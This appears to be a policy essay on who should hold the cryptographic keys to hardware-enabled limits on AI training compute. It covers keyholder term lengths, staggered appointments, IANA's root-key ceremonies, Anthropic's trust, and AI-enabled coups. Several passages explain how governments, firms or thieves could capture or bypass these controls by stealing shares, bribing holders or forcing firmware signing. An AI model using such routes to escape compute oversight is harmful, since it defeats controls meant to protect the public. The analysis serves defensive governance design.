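Putting the key together in one place is risky because anyone who sees it can use it again without the holders. Threshold signatures avoid this by having each holder sign with their own share, then combining the partial signatures into one that the chip can check. The chip needs to store only one public key, which stays the same when the holders change.

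### The missing terms of office

Under Petrie and colleagues' scheme, rule changes would need the signatures of "some key states, or some large majority of all participating states". Their main report sets no terms for the officials who would sign for a state. A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), has an appendix on approvers, supermajorities, vetoes and disagreements. It discusses limited lifetimes for updates but has no heading on approvers' terms of office.

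If a state holds a key, a new government controls that key from its first day in office. No single election can change who controls the keys of several countries, so an international scheme gets its protection from the number of countries rather than from anyone's term. But if the rules give one state a veto, its new government gets that veto immediately. A country could delay the new government's control by dividing its key among nine people with staggered terms.

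Research on AI-enabled coups addresses a different danger, that a small group could use AI to seize power. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that AI developers share their systems' capabilities with "multiple independent stakeholders", disclose how they use compute, and build security that works even against their own senior executives. It also calls for technical expertise in both the executive and legislative branches. The recommendation on sharing does not cover how long stakeholders would keep their access or who could replace them. A government that could replace them at will would soon have the exclusive access that Forethought wants to prevent.

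*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on AI models and the keys that protect them. It quotes advice from the US standards agency NIST that organisations consider rotating this duty to reduce the risk of collusion. Such a rotation does not delay capture by a government that appoints the people on the rota, because it only changes which officeholders are on duty.

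### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses, has used a shared key with rules for replacing its holders since 2010. Digital signatures let computers check that the system's answers are genuine, and those signatures all lead back to this single root key. IANA, the organisation that manages the key, involves volunteers from the technical community so that users do not have to trust its staff alone.

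IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* describes two roles. Fourteen cryptographic officers each attend one or two signing ceremonies a year. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, an officer brings a safety deposit box key, which gives access to the credentials for signing. Another seven people hold smart cards that can decrypt a backup of the root key after a disaster. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires five of the seven for recovery, so three people who had lost their cards or refused to travel could prevent it.

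Officers have no fixed term. IANA can retire an officer who has served more than five years, normally starting with the longest-serving, but it can retire only one at each scheduled ceremony. If an officer resigns, replacing them takes the place of a retirement. Officers serve until a successor from a backup pool is ready. The seven recovery holders have no term limits.

Limiting retirements to one per ceremony has an effect similar to staggered terms. Even with four ceremonies a year, IANA would need two years to retire eight of the fourteen officers. But the limit offers little protection against IANA itself, which chooses the representatives, sets the exact timetable and may dismiss an officer who attends no ceremony for a year. IANA's parent body, ICANN, named eight new representatives on a single day in November 2025, according to NicNames' *Strengthening Root DNSSEC* (2025). New representatives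 can wait in the backup pool, so eight officers did not necessarily change at once.

IANA designed the arrangement to maintain public confidence in the root key. It would be a weak defence against a determined government, because a safety deposit box would not stop a state that had occupied the building. Compute keyholders could still copy the idea of a backup pool.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

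Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has a five-seat trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. They hold no cryptographic keys and influence the company's computing through its board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company went public that November, says the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors.

Anthropic says the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The terms are short so that trustees are "frequently reevaluated by their peers", according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees.

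Politicians appoint none of the trustees under this arrangement, so a new government gains no seats. The danger is a takeover from inside. If a simple majority is enough to elect trustees, three who agree with each other could replace the other two within a year, because terms last only one year. Long staggered terms would slow down this last stage of a takeover.

Of the five original trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remained in October 2026. The former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that Cuéllar favoured the company as a trustee. Still, the prospect of such a job can tempt trustees just as it can tempt judges near the end of their terms, so compute keyholders would need the same bar on working for anyone who had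 sought their approval.

An empty seat has also left the trust without a majority on the board, at least for a time. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors, but one of the four resigned in May and the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including the chief executive, who breaks ties. The trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

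A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls these provisions a "failsafe" for an experimental structure, and the required supermajority rises as the trust gains power. Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement. Such a supermajority is like a parliament with the votes to rewrite the law, and the trustees' terms would not delay it.

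Anthropic also plans staggered terms, but for directors. Once most of its founders have left and their special voting stock is gone, the board will split into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. If Anthropic's trust can still remove the directors it elects, the staggering will slow other shareholders much more than it slows the trust.

### How long the terms would have to be

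The schedule that follows is an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions. A government in power for M years fills M × N / T of the N seats on a body with evenly staggered terms of T years. Two additions make this more realistic. Let g be the number of holders who are friendly to the government when it takes office, and e the number of early exits that it can fill. Its keys then come to at most

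g + e + M × N / T.

To keep it below the action threshold q, this total must not exceed q − 1, which gives

T ≥ M × N / (q − 1 − g − e).

If g and e together reach q − 1, the next scheduled vacancy gives the government control, and no term length can guarantee that the vacancy will come too late for the government to use.

With nine keys and a threshold of five, terms must last nine years, as on the model board, to keep a four-year government from appointing five holders. This assumes that no holder is already friendly to the government and that none leaves early. If one does leave early, terms must last twelve years, because the government fills that vacancy too and can safely be given only three scheduled ones instead of four.

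Most governments have some allies from the start. The table assumes two friendly holders and one early exit.

| Keys needed to act | Keys needed to block | Term to outlast 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 36 years | 72 years | 108 years |
| 6 | 4 | 18 years | 36 years | 54 years |
| 7 | 3 | 12 years | 24 years | 36 years |
| 8 | 2 | 9 years | 18 years | 27 years |
| 9 | 1 | 7.2 years | 14.4 years | 21.6 years |

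Requiring a simple majority of five keys would not work under these assumptions. With seven keys, the terms needed to withstand a four-year government are plausible. But some governments last longer, as Law and Justice's eight years in power in Poland show, and withstanding one that long would take 24-year terms, ten years longer than those of Federal Reserve governors.

Those governors also rarely stay for their full terms. If keyholders served 6.8 years on average, as the governors have, about five of the nine seats would change hands in four years. If two of the remaining holders were friendly to the government, it could have seven keys by the end of its first term, however long the keyholders' legal terms were.

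A backup pool would deal with part of this problem. Whoever appoints a keyholder would also name a substitute, who would take over if the holder left early and serve only the rest of the term. A new government could not fill early vacancies, so e would fall to zero. The terms needed with a threshold of seven would shorten to 9, 18 and 27 years. Substitutes can lose interest or die too, so each seat would need several.

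### Dividing the appointments

Suppose three separate bodies each appoint three of the nine holders, and the government controls only one of those bodies. The seats it can fill then become vacant a third as often. With the same two friendly holders, one early exit and a threshold of seven, twelve-year terms are long enough to prevent capture even by a government that lasts twelve years.

The formula gives a cautious estimate here, because a government that appoints to three seats can never fill more than three, however short the terms are. It would still need four of the other six holders. That protection depends on the other two bodies staying independent. If the government controls two of the three bodies, terms must last 24 years to outlast twelve years of its rule. If it controls all three, as Law and Justice did when it filled Poland's Monetary Policy Council, they must again last 36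 years.

The order of the vacancies matters too. With nine seats and twelve-year terms, one seat opens every sixteen months. The table shows a schedule in which the three bodies take turns.

| Seat | Appointing body | First term ends after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 year 4 months |
| 2 | B | 2 years 8 months |
| 3 | C | 4 years |
| 4 | A | 5 years 4 months |
| 5 | B | 6 years 8 months |
| 6 | C | 8 years |
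| 7 | A | 9 years 4 months |
| 8 | B | 10 years 8 months |
| 9 | C | 12 years |

Every later term lasts twelve years and no holder can serve twice. Each body then fills one seat every four years. If A's three seats came up one after another instead, A would fill all of them within 32 months and then wait more than nine years for the next. A party that controlled A during those 32 months would get three keys from a single election.

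The schedule is weakest at the first appointments, because a government that chose all nine holders would start with every key, and the staggered terms would then delay their replacement. A successor with no allies among them would need between eight years and nine years four months to appoint seven. The three bodies should therefore each make their first appointments separately, while they are controlled by different parties.

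### What a threshold of seven costs

If seven of the nine keys are needed to act, any three holders can block. A government that controls all the appointments and starts with two friendly holders needs only one more, and a vacancy opens within sixteen months. If it starts with none, it reaches three in 2.7 to 4 years. With a threshold of five, it would need five holders to block, which would take 5.3 to 6.7 years.

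Longer terms help only a little. Terms would have to be eighteen years to keep a government in office for four years below three keys, even if it started with no friendly keyholders and none left early. A government that starts with two friendly keyholders and can fill one early vacancy gets three keys regardless of term length.

The harm depends on what happens when keyholders refuse to sign. If they must approve each very large training run, refusal leaves the restriction in place, so three keys don't help a government that wants to train a dangerous model. But Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips might have to install regular updates, perhaps every three months, or stop working. If those updates needed seven signatures, three holders could shut down every chip in the scheme within about three months by refusing to sign. A government that controlled those three holders could use that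 threat to get almost anything else it wanted.

One remedy is to set different thresholds for different decisions. Five signatures could renew the existing rules, while changing the rules or the list of keyholders would take seven. A government would then need five keys to force a shutdown, but still seven to loosen the restrictions. The companion report on international security has headings for extending an update's lifetime when approvers disagree and for falling back on a basic set of rules.

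Vacancies also count as refusals. With three seats empty, six willing holders could not act, just as Taiwan's eight remaining justices were too few to meet their court's new quorum. Letting holders stay until they are replaced would prevent this, but with the same drawback as in Spain. It would be better to use the backup pool first, because it fills the seat without a new appointment.

### Bribery, pressure and stolen shares

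Long terms make sitting keyholders more valuable targets because new ones are appointed less often. A government can try to win them over only while it is in power, but a large AI company or a foreign intelligence service doesn't face elections and can keep trying for a keyholder's whole term.

If such an organisation won over 2% of the remaining independent holders each year and kept them until they left, twelve-year terms would eventually give it about one of the nine keys at any time. With 36-year terms it would have between two and three, close to the number that can block. The 2% is invented, but whatever the rate, longer terms give the organisation more time to win over each holder. Terms long enough to stop a twelve-year government from capturing the keys could therefore help a more patient organisation do so.

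Pressure can also work quickly and in the open. OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Altman returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and that most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep him out. Keyholders who refused a popular government's request might be in the same position.

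Shares can also be stolen. A thief who copies one holder's share this year and another's next year could collect seven over a long term without winning over any holder. Proactive secret sharing prevents this by renewing the shares while keeping the same key and holders.

In the earlier example, the key was 7 and three holders had the shares 10, 13 and 16. To renew the shares, each holder makes up a random line that starts at zero, keeps their own point on it and sends the other holders theirs. Everyone adds these numbers to their own share and erases the old one. If the lines together rise by 5 at each step, the new shares are 15, 23 and 31. They still give the key, 7, because the added lines all start at zero. But a thief who has the first holder's old share, 10, and the second holder's new one, 23, would draw the wrong line and get −3. Shares from different periods can't be combined to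 find the key, so the thief has to steal enough of them between one renewal and the next.

The same technique can pass shares to a new group when a holder's term ends, so that the former holder's share no longer works with the current ones. But the key stays the same, so seven people who kept their shares from the same period could still rebuild it. To prevent this, at least three of the nine holders have to erase their old shares each time.

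Renewing the shares doesn't help against bribery either, because a holder who has sold one share will receive the next and can sell that too. Rotating who is on duty, as NIST advises, helps less with seven keys than with two, because nearly every holder has to take part in every decision. Only the end of the term reliably removes a corrupt holder, unless somebody discovers the corruption and the rules allow dismissal. But a rule that allows dismissal for corruption also gives a government a pretext for dismissing honest holders, as the dispute over Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook's mortgage showed.

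### Twelve-year terms in a fast-moving field

A keyholder who started a twelve-year term in early 2027 would be signing until early 2039. Anthropic's trust shows how much can change in less time. Its first version appeared in investment documents in 2021, and five years later the trust could elect most of the board of a company that investors expected to value at more than a trillion dollars.

New training methods could make the keys less important. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that limits on training work only if advanced models need large, monitored groups of chips, and if models trained below the limit are not dangerous. Developers might learn to train a dangerous model across many groups of chips, each too small to need permission. The keyholders would still control the large data centres, but the dangerous training would happen elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues accept that their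 design would probably govern only the most compute-intensive AI.

Officials could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored chips, lowering the permitted size of a group of chips, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. The first two would probably require a rule change, which three of the nine keyholders could block. That threshold makes the body hard to capture but also slow to adapt. A legislature would be right to worry that keyholders chosen for their knowledge of today's AI will misjudge future AI.

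Short-lived rules are a partial answer. The holders could serve for twelve years while each set of rules expired after a few months or a year, so the body would have to re-examine the evidence. This again raises the question of what happens if the holders fail to agree, and the lower threshold for renewing existing rules would matter even more.

Shorter terms are another option if the three appointing bodies really are independent. With six-year terms, a government that controlled one body could still fill at most three seats. But if it gained a second body, six-year terms would offer less protection than twelve-year terms. In four years it would fill four scheduled seats, and two friendly holders and one early exit would give it the seven keys it needed. With twelve-year terms, it would have five keys in the same circumstances.

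If the most dangerous decisions come within the next few years, the length of a full term will hardly matter, because the first nine keyholders and whoever fills the first two or three vacancies will make those decisions.

### Governments that do not have to wait

Cryptography makes a group of keyholders harder to capture by legislation than an ordinary court or board. A parliament can add two seats to a court by passing a law. To add two keyholders under this scheme, it would also need seven existing holders to sign an update that makes the chips accept the new signatures. Dismissing a holder by law would not give the government that holder's share.

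The advantage disappears if someone else can change the firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that chips with Secure Boot run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Designs that adapt existing chips would therefore depend heavily on the chip designer. A government that could force the designer to sign new firmware would not need any of the nine keyholders. Some chips also block older firmware versions. This normally keeps attackers from bringing back old flaws, but here it would stop a later government from simply reinstalling the old rules.

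A government can also pressure the holders through the courts or the police. Spreading them across several countries would put some outside its jurisdiction, and IANA already looks for geographical diversity in its representatives. For keys to a country's own data centres, though, foreign holders would strengthen the democratic objection, because voters would have even less say over them than over judges a previous parliament chose.

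Seizing the data centres might gain the government very little if the enclosures worked as Petrie and colleagues intend, because trying to open one would wipe the chip's secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. But they expect early versions may have only minimal physical protection, or rely on locks, seals and cameras. A state could defeat those much more easily than it could get around nine staggered terms.

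Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to make its own chips could also leave an international agreement gradually, by producing chips without the guarantee processor. The delay would then be the time it took to build or buy enough of them, and the keyholders' terms would not affect it.

In their model, states would have reason to stay in such an agreement if others could detect cheating quickly enough to keep a cheater's chance of winning the race at 75% or less. Governments would also have to believe that uncoordinated development carried at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that winning would not be much better than keeping the existing balance of power. An election can suddenly change those beliefs, and a new government that thought the risk was 2% could start ordering other chips in its first week.
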